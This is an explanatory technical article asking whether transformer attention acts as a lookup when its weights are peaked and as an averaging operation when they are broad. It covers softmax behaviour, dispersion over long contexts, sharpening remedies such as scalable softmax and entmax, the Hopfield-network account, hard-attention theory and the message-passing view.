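# Can transformer attention be read as lookup when it is peaked and as averaging when it is broad?

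## What does an attention head compute, and what would count as a lookup or an average?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Most of its arithmetic processes each token's vector separately, and only attention moves information between tokens. An attention head, which is a single unit of attention, assigns a non-negative weight to each token it can draw on. These attention weights sum to one, and the head uses them to output a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens.

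Attention weights are commonly read in two ways. If one or a few tokens hold nearly all the weight (peaked attention), the head seems to perform a lookup, selecting an item by matching and passing on its content. If many tokens share the weight (broad attention), the head seems to average, producing a result that depends on many items together. Both readings are older than the transformer, and both have some merit. But "peaked" and "broad" describe only how the weight is distributed, so concluding that a head performs a lookup or an average requires a further argument.

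### From tokens to weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation and gave attention its standard form. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It matches the query of the attending token against the keys of the visible tokens, and it averages the values. For an attending token i and a visible token j, the score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension d:

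sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The softmax function then turns the row of scores into weights, and the weights mix the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

An attention head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens. The head's weights on one input form its attention pattern, which has one row for each attending token.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. If token A scores 2 higher than token B, A gets e² (about 7.4) times B's weight, whatever the other scores are. The score margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest, therefore strongly affects how peaked a row can be. No finite score produces a weight of exactly zero. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance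 d, so at the original model's d = 64 it typically has a magnitude of about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push softmax into regions where its gradients are tiny and training stalls.

Language models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and so makes its weight exactly zero. The fifth token can attend only to itself and the four tokens before it, and the first token can attend only to itself. The first token's attention weights are therefore always perfectly peaked, regardless of how well its query matches its key.

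Each layer runs several heads side by side. The original model had eight, each working in 64 dimensions, while the token's full vector had 512. The layer adds the heads' outputs to the token's running vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream because every layer reads from it and adds to it. After attention comes the feed-forward layer, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Because it processes each position separately, it can transform the information attention has brought to a token but can't bring in more from other tokens.

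Vaswani and colleagues wrote that attention links any two positions in a single step, but with "reduced effective resolution due to averaging attention-weighted positions". They proposed multiple heads to counteract this.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the same computation so that it falls into two parts. The query and key matrices only ever act together, as the product W_QᵀW_K. This is the QK circuit, and it settles which tokens a head reads from. The value matrix likewise acts only together with an output matrix W_O, which maps the head's result back into the residual stream. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, and it settles what the head writes once it has read. What the head adds at token i is

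Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at token j. Given the weight, token j's contribution depends on token j alone.

A thought experiment in the same work illustrates the division. We run a model once, record every attention pattern, and then run the model again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and we ignore layer normalisation (a rescaling step), the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The nonlinearity in attention therefore comes entirely from how the attention weights are computed.

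The split also limits what a head can do. If a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In each case it attends back to "keep", and what it writes depends on "keep", not on the word it is writing to. It behaves like a lookup table with one entry for "keep" where the task needs two. Elhage and colleagues found this limitation in the weights of small one-layer models, where such errors are frequent.

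An attention pattern therefore shows only what the QK circuit computes. Two heads with identical patterns can write entirely different outputs because their OV circuits can differ.

### A worked example, and four measures of concentration

Suppose four visible tokens have single-number values of 10, 2, 4 and 8, and scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the first token's weight is 54.6/57.6, or about 0.948, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.017. The output is 0.948 × 10 + 0.017 × (2 + 4 + 8), or about 9.72. If the four scores were equal, every weight would be 0.25 and the output would be 6, the mean of the values.

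Hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, would return exactly 10 in the first case. Its average-hard form, which splits the weight equally among tokens tied for the highest score, would return 6 in the second, as softmax does. In both cases the output must stay within the range from 2 to 10. The same holds for vectors. A proposition in *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, states that the result of attention is always a convex combination of the values, which means it lies between them.

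Researchers measure how concentrated a row is in several ways. The simplest measure is the largest weight. Another is entropy, H = −Σ a ln a, which ranges from 0 when one token has all the weight to ln n when n tokens have equal weights. The exponential of entropy, called the effective number of tokens, is easier to picture. A row with an effective number of 4 has the same entropy as a row of four tokens with equal weights. A fourth measure is the smallest number of tokens that together have at least 90% of the weight. The last column of the table adds a longer row, in which one token has half the weight and a hundred others have 0.005 each.

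| Measure | Scores 4, 0, 0, 0 | Four equal scores | One token at 0.5, a hundred at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.948 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.26 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Effective number of tokens | 1.3 | 4 | 20 |
| Tokens holding 90% of the weight | 1 | 4 | 81 |

The measures agree on the short rows but disagree sharply on the long one, where one token outweighs any other by a factor of a hundred, yet the effective number is 20 and the 90% count is 81. Whether such a row is peaked or broad depends on the measure, so a claim that attention in some model "is sparse" means little unless one knows which measure was used and how many tokens were visible. For example, an effective number of 4 is the maximum for a row of four tokens but a very narrow focus in a row of ten thousand.

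### Where the two readings come from

Attention entered machine translation as a softened form of word alignment, an older method of deciding which source word each translated word comes from. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) wanted to avoid compressing a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. Before producing each word, their decoder scored every source position, applied softmax to the scores, and used the results as weights in a sum of the source vectors. They described each weight as the probability that the target word is aligned to a given source word, and the sum as an "expected annotation". This description supports both the lookup and the averaging reading, because the probability concerns a single correct source word, while the expectation is an average over candidates.

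Bahdanau and colleagues' favourite example doesn't fit either lookup or averaging very well. The model translated "the man" as "l'homme". A hard alignment would tie "l'" to "the", but choosing between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" also requires knowing the noun. The model put weight on both words and got the article right. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted this as the two words supplying different information for one decision, which is quite different from averaging two candidates. They based this interpretation on a plot of the weights and did not test what would happen if either word were removed.

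The lookup reading has a more direct ancestor in memory networks, a 2014 design for question answering that stored sentences and searched them. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) describes a basic version that retrieved the single highest-scoring memory, an argmax, and could then retrieve a second one given the first. An argmax gives no useful gradient, so training needed labels that marked the relevant sentences. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) replaced the argmax with softmax weights, which let the network learn from questions and answers alone. On a set of 20 synthetic question types with 1,000 training problems each, the best jointly trained softmax version had a mean error of 12.6%, against 6.7% for the argmax network with labels. With 10,000 problems each, the errors were 4.2% and 3.2%. Because the two networks differ in their labels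 as well as their selection rule, these gaps don't isolate the effect of softmax. Softmax was introduced to make the lookup trainable without those labels, and averaging was a consequence. *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) places the transformer in the same lineage.

The terms "hard" and "soft" attention come from image captioning. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) computed one set of weights over regions of an image and used it in two ways. Their soft version averaged the regions according to the weights. Their hard version treated each weight as the probability that its region is the right place to look, and drew one region at random using these probabilities. This differs from hard attention as defined above, which always takes the top scorer. In the four-token example, the random version would return 10 about 95% of the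 time and one of 2, 4 or 8 otherwise, with a mean of 9.72. The soft version would return 9.72 every time, which is not the value of any token. Xu and colleagues showed that soft attention approximates the average prediction over all the places the hard version might look. So a weight can be read as a degree of belief about where to look, but only approximately, and only in a model built around that idea.

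Attention uses a formula that statisticians had by 1964. Given known pairs of inputs and outputs, one can guess the output at a new input by copying the output of the nearest known input, averaging the outputs of the k nearest, or averaging all the outputs with weights that fall off with distance. The last method is Nadaraya–Watson regression, or kernel smoothing, where the kernel is the function that sets the weights. The web notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) builds attention from nearest neighbours in this order, with the query as the new input, keys as known inputs and values as known outputs. It also criticizes the name "attention", because human attention is selective and this procedure gives some weight to every available vector.

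Softmax attention is exactly Gaussian kernel smoothing if queries and keys have length one, which *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) assumes. Then ½‖k − q‖² = 1 − k·q, so the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖k − q‖²/2h²) equals exp(k·q/h²) times a constant, which cancels when the weights are made to sum to one. The bandwidth h, which sets how far the kernel reaches, is the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores. Without the length condition, each key's weight is also multiplied by exp(‖k‖²/2h²), so a long key gets more weight than its distance from the query would give it. In the same framework, top-k attention, which gives weight only to the k highest-scoring tokens, is Gaussian smoothing over the k nearest neighbours.

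On this view, lookup and averaging are the narrow and wide settings of one estimator, which explains why a single formula fits both descriptions. But the analogy is inexact. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019), an early published statement of it, notes that the transformer's kernel is asymmetric because queries and keys pass through different matrices. The score from token A to token B can be high while the score from B to A is low, so "similarity" describes the scores only loosely. Also, the known outputs in regression are samples of the function being estimated, whereas a transformer learns its values, which need not be samples of any function.

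### Shape, operation and role

The statement "This head looks up the subject of the verb" contains three claims, about shape, operation and role. The first is that the weights in a row are peaked. The second is that the output carries the content of the selected token and hardly depends on the content of the others. The third is that later layers use this output as information about the subject. The attention pattern alone settles only the first claim.

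Which operation a head performs depends on the tokens' values as much as on the attention weights. If the fourth token's value in the worked example changes from 8 to 800 while the peaked weights stay the same, the output rises from 9.72 to about 23.5, and a token with under 2% of the weight supplies more than half of it. With equal weights and values of 40, 0, 0 and 0, the output is 10, and all of it comes from one token. A head therefore performs a lookup if its output stays close to the selected token's value when the other tokens' values vary over the range they actually take. The other tokens' keys still matter, because a token with a better match would have been selected instead. Every attention output is a weighted average by definition, so "averaging" needs a stricter sense, in which several tokens each contribute a share large enough to make a difference.

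Even when a head looks up a single vector, that vector may contain information about many words, not just the one at that position. Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that each of their source vectors holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words. The same is true of the residual stream above a transformer's first layer, where earlier heads have already mixed information from different tokens.

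A head's role is harder still to infer from its attention weights. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared translation attention weights, which looked like word alignments, with the output of a standard alignment program. It concluded that attention arguably does not play the functional role of an alignment, at least not as in older translation systems, because it may settle on source words that match neither the program's choice nor intuition. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose OV circuit has large negative eigenvalues, which means, roughly, that they write back the negative of what they read. Such a head has a peaked pattern and selects a single token, but its function may be to erase information. Other heads give much of their weight to one fixed token, often the first, whatever the input (an attention sink).

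To tell from the shape of a head's attention weights whether it performs a lookup or an average, we also need to know about its values. The role of that operation in the model depends on how later layers use the head's output. We can investigate both in a trained model by comparing the sizes of the values, or by overwriting the head's output and seeing whether the predictions change.

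## When does softmax attention become a lookup, and when an average?

Larger gaps between the scores make a row of attention weights more peaked, so softmax acts more like a lookup. Extra visible tokens usually make the row broader, so it acts more like an average. The same query and best-matching key can therefore give a peaked row in a short text and a broad one in a long text.

### The two limits

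Let gⱼ be the gap between the highest score in a row and the score of token j, so that the top token has a gap of zero. Suppose we multiply every score by a positive number β, the inverse of the temperature. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the highest score gives

aⱼ = exp(−βgⱼ) / Σₗ exp(−βgₗ)

As β grows without bound, exp(−βg) goes to zero for every token with a positive gap g and stays at 1 for a token with no gap. The weight of a single top-scoring token therefore goes to 1, and if k tokens tie for the top score, the weight of each goes to 1/k. This limit is average-hard attention. As β shrinks to zero, every exponential goes to 1, so each of the n visible tokens gets weight 1/n whatever its score, and the output is the mean of the visible values.

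In a row of fixed length, attention changes smoothly between the averaging and lookup limits. In the earlier four-token example, the output rises from 6 at β = 0 to about 7.20 at β = 0.25, 9.72 at β = 1 and 9.995 at β = 2.

The hard limit and real softmax differ most when scores are nearly tied. If one token's score is 0.01 higher than another's, the limit puts all the weight on the higher-scoring token. With softmax, β has to reach about 220 before that token gets 90% of the pair's combined weight. At ordinary score sizes, softmax splits the weight between the two almost equally.

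### How large a lead a lookup needs

Suppose one token leads n − 1 equal competitors by a margin m. For every unit a competitor adds to the softmax denominator, the leader adds eᵐ, so the leader's weight is

a = eᵐ / (eᵐ + n − 1)

Suppose one position's score exceeds the n − 1 others, which are all equal, by a margin m. With m = 5, eᵐ is about 148, so the top-scoring position gets a weight of about 0.60 against 100 competitors and 0.015 against 10,000. To get a weight of a, it needs a margin of m = ln(n − 1) + ln(a/(1 − a)), so each tenfold increase in competitors raises the margin needed for the same weight by about 2.3.

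| Equal competitors | Leader's weight at a margin of 5 | Margin for half the weight | Margin for 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

In practice, the other tokens' scores are unequal. If m is the gap between the two highest scores, every other token scores at least m below the top one, and the formula gives the top token's minimum possible weight.

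The leader's content can remain in the output even when its weight is small. At a margin of 5 against 10,000 competitors, the leader still has 148 times the weight of any other token. If all values were vectors of length one pointing in unrelated directions, the competitors' values would mostly cancel, and their weighted sum would have a length of about 0.010 against the leader's 0.015. The output would be short, but it would still point mainly towards the leader's value. If the competitors' values shared a direction, their weighted sum would be much longer than the leader's contribution.

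### Dispersion

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, turned this arithmetic into a general result about transformers. They call a function sharp if its output depends on only a fixed number of its inputs, however many inputs there are. The maximum of a list is sharp and the mean is not. Their lemma concerns scores that always stay between two fixed bounds. If the bounds lie δ apart, then at a temperature of 1 every weight satisfies

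e^(−δ)/n ≤ aⱼ ≤ e^δ/n

Both ends shrink in proportion to 1/n, so every weight goes to zero as tokens accumulate. This is dispersion.

Their theorem shows that the scores in a standard transformer have such bounds. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of input vectors, which fits inside a bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map a closed, bounded region to another one. Attention outputs are weighted averages of values, so they stay within the same bounds as the values. Queries and keys, and therefore their dot products, stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text, so every head that attends to the whole context must eventually disperse as the text gets longer.

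The proof assumes a nonzero temperature, continuous layers and attention over the full context. It also assumes that scores have a lower bound, which some designs violate. ALiBi, a method of encoding position, subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the token's distance. The exponentials of the scores then shrink geometrically with distance, and their sum stays bounded however long the text becomes.

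The context length at which the theorem forces dispersion depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread by running a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two small open models from Google. In Gemma 2B the spread averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In Gemma 7B the average was 5.82 and the maximum 32.74. Over 4,000 tokens, a spread of 5.69 caps any single weight at about 0.07, while a spread of 14.78 allows a weight above 0.99. A spread of 32.74 would allow one token to hold half the weight in a context of more than 100 trillion tokens. The theorem therefore constrains a typical head at ordinary context lengths but has no practical effect on the most extreme heads.

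Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to observe dispersion directly. Each item in a set had one of ten classes and a random priority between 0 and 1, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. It trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Guessing would give 10%. The attention weights flattened as the sets grew.

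Besides dispersion, the closer priorities in larger sets probably contribute to that decline. Among n random priorities, the highest exceeds the second highest by 1/(n + 1) on average, which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. A head that scores priorities only approximately will therefore sometimes rank the wrong item first. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give it as a reason against simply switching a trained model to hard attention.

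Dispersion is harmful because it erases differences between inputs. Consider a set with one item of type A and many of type B. As the set grows and the weight on A goes to zero, the head's output approaches its output for a set of only B items, and past some length the two round to the same value in the computer's number format. Residual connections preserve A's content at its own position. But if every later head has dispersed too, none can bring that content to the position where the model makes its prediction.

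### Sharpening the scores

The simplest remedy is to lower the temperature when a row looks too flat. Veličković and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a good temperature from the row's entropy and applied it to the trained network without changing its weights. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. These gains are statistically reliable but small. The same curve didn't work when applied without fine-tuning to Gemma 2B on algorithm problems, where a single number often spans several tokens and a head shouldn't focus on just one. It did help on nearly all of the thirty algorithms when the model was fine-tuned with it. Veličković and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

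A second remedy ties the sharpening to length. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s ln n, where s is a learned number for each head. A leader with margin m then has a weight of roughly

a ≈ 1 / (1 + n^(1 − sm))

If m is greater than 1/s, the largest weight goes to 1 as n grows. If all the scores lie within 1/s of each other, every weight goes to zero. The boundary between lookup and averaging therefore no longer shifts as the text gets longer. With s = 0.43, a value Nakanishi uses for illustration, the boundary is about 2.3, and a margin of 5 against 10,000 competitors now gives a weight above 0.999 instead of 0.015. In a model with 162 million parameters trained on 1,024 tokens, this scaling kept prediction loss low and allowed reasonably accurate retrieval of a planted fact at up to about ten times that length.

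Too much sharpening can also stop attention from moving information between tokens. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a simplified layer in which each token matches itself best and all others equally well. Below a critical β, every token's attention output is the overall mean. Above it, every token attends only to itself, which is a perfect lookup but brings in nothing from other tokens. At the critical point, β times the gap between a token's score with itself and its score with any other token equals ln n. This is also where the margin formula gives the top-scoring token half the weight.

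Researchers disagree about how fast β should grow with n. Practical systems use ln n or its square, while analyses that treat scores as random Gaussian numbers arrive at the square root of ln n. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) explains the disagreement by how many tokens score close to the top one. Let N(t) be the number of tokens within a gap t of the top score, including the top token. The critical scale is the maximum of ln N(t)/t over all positive t. If the other tokens all score the same fixed amount below the top one, this scale grows as ln n. If the scores are Gaussian, the gap between the top score and most of the others widens as n grows, so a smaller β is enough.

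For example, suppose ten tokens score 1 below the top token and another 10,000 score 5 below it. The ratio is ln 11/1, about 2.4, for the near group and ln 10,011/5, about 1.8, for all the tokens together. The near group's ratio is larger, so those ten tokens set the critical scale. At β = 1, the 10,000 lowest-scoring tokens hold about 94% of the weight. At β = 2.4, the top token has 51%, the ten near it have 46% together, and the other 10,000 have 3%.

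Experiments suggest that no single rule fits every model. Hayase and Karakida tested Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens and found that it predicted best when β grew as ln n raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. When they let a small GPT model learn its own scaling, the best-fitting power was 0.4 to 0.5. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise derives the critical scale from the distribution of keys near the query, not from global features of the context.

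### Allowing exact zeros

Softmax disperses because every visible token takes a little weight. Sparsemax removes that cause. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses τ so that the rest sum to one:

aⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − τ)

Under sparsemax, scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give a threshold of 3 and weights of exactly 1, 0, 0 and 0. In general, a top score that leads by at least 1 takes all the weight, however many scores there are. If it leads n − 1 equal scores by a smaller margin m, its weight is m + (1 − m)/n, which falls towards m as n grows. A lead of 0.5 therefore always gives it at least half the weight, whereas under softmax its weight would fall towards zero. Entmax is a family of functions with a parameter α that gives softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2, and α can also be larger than 2.

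In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) proved that entmax attention can stay concentrated as length grows, and tested it on small transformers trained on sequences of 64 tokens. They also built an adaptive version that rescales the scores by a learned function of length and content. One test was associative recall, in which the model must match queries to stored key–value pairs, and another was copying a sequence. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

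| Attention | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Copying, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 85.5 |
| Softmax scaled by ln n | 90.6 | 26.7 | 95.8 |
| Top-k attention, k = 32 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 66.8 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive entmax | 99.0 | 95.3 | 86.6 |

Giving some tokens a weight of exactly zero does not by itself ensure good performance on longer inputs. Plain entmax did worse than softmax on copying and on recall at 16,384 tokens. Top-k attention failed on copying, recall and sorting. Adaptive entmax was by far the best at recall but not at copying, and every method scored zero on sorting at eight times the training length. Plain softmax still answered 80% of recall questions correctly at 256 times its training length. Half of the heads in these models used ALiBi, which limits dispersion, as explained above.

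*TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, points out that replacements for softmax need specialised code that doesn't work with standard fast attention software, so its model rescales the scores instead. Vasylenko and colleagues relied on a purpose-built program to compute entmax quickly.

### Dispersion in a trained retriever

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured how dispersion affects a head's output as well as its weights. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read many documents and name the one that answers a question. On one standard set of web questions, its accuracy was 95.8% with 500 documents and 0.2% with 10,000. In the layer where the model begins to settle on its answer, they split the attention output into the relevant document's contribution and that of all the others. The relevant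 document's share, measured by vector length, fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output's total length fell by only about 36%.

The last figure shows that the irrelevant documents' values added up to an output of nearly the original size, instead of cancelling as vectors in unrelated directions would. Later layers therefore received a strong signal with the wrong content.

The more directly a remedy dealt with the many competing documents, the more it helped. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which lets a head write less when it has no good match, raised accuracy at 10,000 documents only to 2.5%. Scaling by ln n raised it to about 17%, and keeping only the 256 best-scoring documents raised it to 18.8%. A conventional search model built on the same base model reached 20.2%. Even with the ln n scaling, the relevant document received only 1.9% of the attention in that layer,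 up from 0.18%. The relevant document's own scores also fell as the collection grew, so part of the failure was in matching and would have remained even if all the attention had gone to the top-scoring document.

### The Hopfield account

A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory that stores patterns and recovers one of them from a partial or noisy cue. Ramsauer and colleagues designed a version whose update rule has the same form as attention. The network stores patterns x₁ to x_N as the columns of a matrix X. Given a current state ξ, it computes

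ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The state is the query and the stored patterns are the keys. With β = 1/√d, the softmax part is exactly the same as in a transformer. Each update lowers an energy function or leaves it unchanged, and repeated updates bring the energy to a stationary value.

Whether the network retrieves a single pattern depends on that pattern's separation, Δᵢ = xᵢ·xᵢ − maxⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, where the maximum runs over the other patterns. The separation is the score margin that pattern i would have if the query were xᵢ itself. If no pattern is longer than M, the error after one update satisfies

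‖ξ_new − xᵢ‖ ≤ 2M(N − 1) exp(−β(Δᵢ − 2Mr))

where r is the larger of two distances from xᵢ, that of the query and that of the nearby point where repeated updates would settle.

By the margin argument, a query at distance r from xᵢ still gives xᵢ a score at least Δᵢ − 2Mr higher than any other pattern's. The other patterns together get at most (N − 1) exp(−β(Δᵢ − 2Mr)) of the weight, and each unit of misplaced weight moves the output by at most 2M. The resulting bound on the retrieval error shrinks exponentially with the separation but grows with the number of patterns. The separation has to grow with ln N to keep the bound constant, just as the margin did.

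This is compatible with another of Ramsauer and colleagues' results, that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with their dimension. That theorem also makes the patterns longer as the dimension rises, so they can be farther apart. In the two settings for which they give constants, their formula guarantees only 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 10 in 75.

Repeated updates can lead to three kinds of fixed point:

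- A well-separated pattern has a fixed point close to it, and the network retrieves that pattern.
- A cluster of similar patterns, well separated from the rest, has a fixed point near the cluster, and the network returns roughly their average.
- When no pattern stands out, there is one fixed point near the mean of all the patterns.

In the cluster case, attention is both a lookup and an average, because the query matches a group and the output averages its members. Ramsauer and colleagues used these three cases to classify the heads of BERT, an early language model.

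The account idealises attention in two ways. First, it derives values from keys, because the network returns a mixture of the same patterns it compared with the query, or a linear transformation of that mixture. A transformer computes its values with a separate matrix, so two tokens can have well-separated keys but nearly identical values, or the reverse. A small retrieval error among keys is therefore weak evidence of how much the output depends on the other tokens.

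Second, fixed points describe the result of repeated updates, whereas a transformer layer makes only one. With stored patterns +1 and −1, β = 2, and a starting state of 0.1, the first update gives weights of about 0.60 and 0.40 and a new state of 0.20, which is an average. Further updates move the state to about 0.96, which is close to a lookup. Ramsauer and colleagues' one-update guarantee holds only when the pattern is well separated and the query starts near enough to it. The next layer doesn't continue the iteration, because it has different matrices and new keys.

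### What lookups and averages can compute

Theorists often replace softmax with idealised operations to find out what a transformer could compute. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language with two operations for attention. "Select" compares every query with every key and marks each pair as a match or not. "Aggregate" gives each position the average of the values at the positions it matched.

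A program that reverses a text selects, for each position, only the position equally far from the other end. The average of a single value is that value, so this is a lookup. To find the length n of a text, a program selects every position and averages a sequence that has a 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The result is 1/n, which a feed-forward layer can invert to get n. The attention weights are uniform in this case, but the average is used to count the tokens rather than to blend their content.

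Selection in RASP gives equal weight to every match and none to other tokens, so it is a form of average-hard attention. A stricter idealisation, unique-hard attention, picks exactly one token and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. The difference matters for majority, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s. One average-hard attention head is enough for this task. It gives all tokens equal scores and assigns a value of +1 to each 1 and −1 to each 0, so the mean is positive exactly when the 1s are in the majority.

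A transformer with unique-hard attention and any fixed number of layers and heads can't solve majority for strings of every length. This follows from a theorem in Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020). For any such transformer and any long enough input, one can fix a small share of the symbols, say 10%, so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c doesn't grow with length. If those c symbols are fixed too, nearly 90% of the string is still free, and filling it with ones or with zeros changes the majority but not the output. In *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) placed unique-hard transformers within a class of simple circuits that can't compute majority, and showed that average-hard transformers can recognize languages outside that class.

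Softmax can average exactly, because equal scores give equal weights at every length, and the scores don't need to be large. The result can be hard to read, though. If two symbols are coded as +1 and −1, a majority of one among 10,001 gives a mean of only 1/10,001. Softmax can only approximate lookup. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2024) showed that softmax transformers can simulate hard-attention ones if the temperature is low enough. How low it must be depends on the smallest gap between the top score and the rest.

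If that gap stays fixed as the text grows, β only has to grow as ln n. In some lookups, though, the gap shrinks. Suppose a head must find the last token and the score of position i is i/n. Neighbouring scores then differ by 1/n, and the last token's weight in a long text is close to 1 − exp(−β/n). For that weight to reach 99%, β has to be about 4.6n, which is 4,600 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 46,000 for one of 10,000.

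## Is attention a form of message passing or belief propagation?

Attention fits the general definition of message passing almost exactly. In message passing, each node of a graph updates itself from messages that its neighbours send, and the tokens in a transformer exchange information in a similar way in every layer. Belief propagation is a message-passing algorithm that computes probabilities. The claim that attention is belief propagation is much stronger, because belief propagation has specific rules for combining messages, and the weighted average that attention uses usually doesn't follow them.

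### Attention on a complete graph of tokens

Graph neural networks learn from data that consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as molecules, whose nodes are atoms. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, describes one layer of such a network in three steps. For each neighbour j of node i, the layer constructs a message from the two nodes' vectors. It then combines the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum. Finally, it updates node i:

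mᵢⱼ = ψ(hᵢ, hⱼ)

mᵢ = ⨁ⱼ mᵢⱼ

hᵢ′ = φ(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Here ψ and φ are learned functions and ⨁ is the combining operation. In attention, every token is a neighbour of every token, including itself. The message from j to i is the value vⱼ times the attention weight aᵢⱼ, which is the strength of the edge. The combining operation is a sum, and the update consists of the residual connection and the feed-forward layer. A causal mask deletes the edges that run from later tokens to earlier ones. Because the sum ignores order, information about word order has to come from the tokens' vectors or the attention scores.

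*A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs* (2020) credits this view to an earlier text by Joshi. If we apply the same formula only along the edges of a given graph, we get a graph attention network, a design from 2018. The main difference is that a transformer has no given graph.

In the message-passing view, a peaked row passes on the message from one edge, and a broad row takes roughly the mean over a neighbourhood. The same layer can do both, so this view doesn't favour lookup or averaging.

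In message passing, a message should depend only on its sender and receiver, but aᵢⱼ also depends on every other token's score through the softmax denominator. Attention fits this definition if token j instead sends two things, exp(sᵢⱼ)vⱼ and exp(sᵢⱼ), and the receiver adds up each kind separately and divides the first total by the second. The second total grows with the number of matching tokens and the strength of their matches, but the division removes it from the head's output.

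Repeated averaging on a graph makes the nodes' vectors more and more alike, a known side effect called over-smoothing. Suppose two tokens hold the numbers 0 and 10, and each gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. After one round they hold 3 and 7, and after two rounds 4.2 and 5.8. Dussolle and Liò (2025), in *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?*, review proofs that stacked attention layers also drive all tokens towards one common vector, under certain assumptions and without residual connections or feed-forward layers. They also show that letting tokens interact in groups larger than pairs doesn't prevent over-smoothing.

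### Why a mean loses the count

Suppose a token attends equally to two tokens with values 10 and 2, so the output is 6. If the text contains two copies of each, the weights fall from 1/2 to 1/4 and the output is still 6, whereas a plain sum would rise from 12 to 24. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) states the general rule that a mean is the same for a collection of items and for k copies of that collection, so it captures the proportions of the items but not their number.

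Zhang and Xie (2019) proved in *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* that attention, even with unequal weights, can't tell apart two collections that contain the same items in the same proportions, whatever function computes the scores. Copying every item k times multiplies both the weighted sum of values and the softmax denominator by k, so the factors cancel. Zhang and Xie also proved that these are the only collections that attention can never tell apart.

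This affects lookups as well as averages. If two identical tokens share nearly all the weight, the head's output is almost the same as if only one were there.

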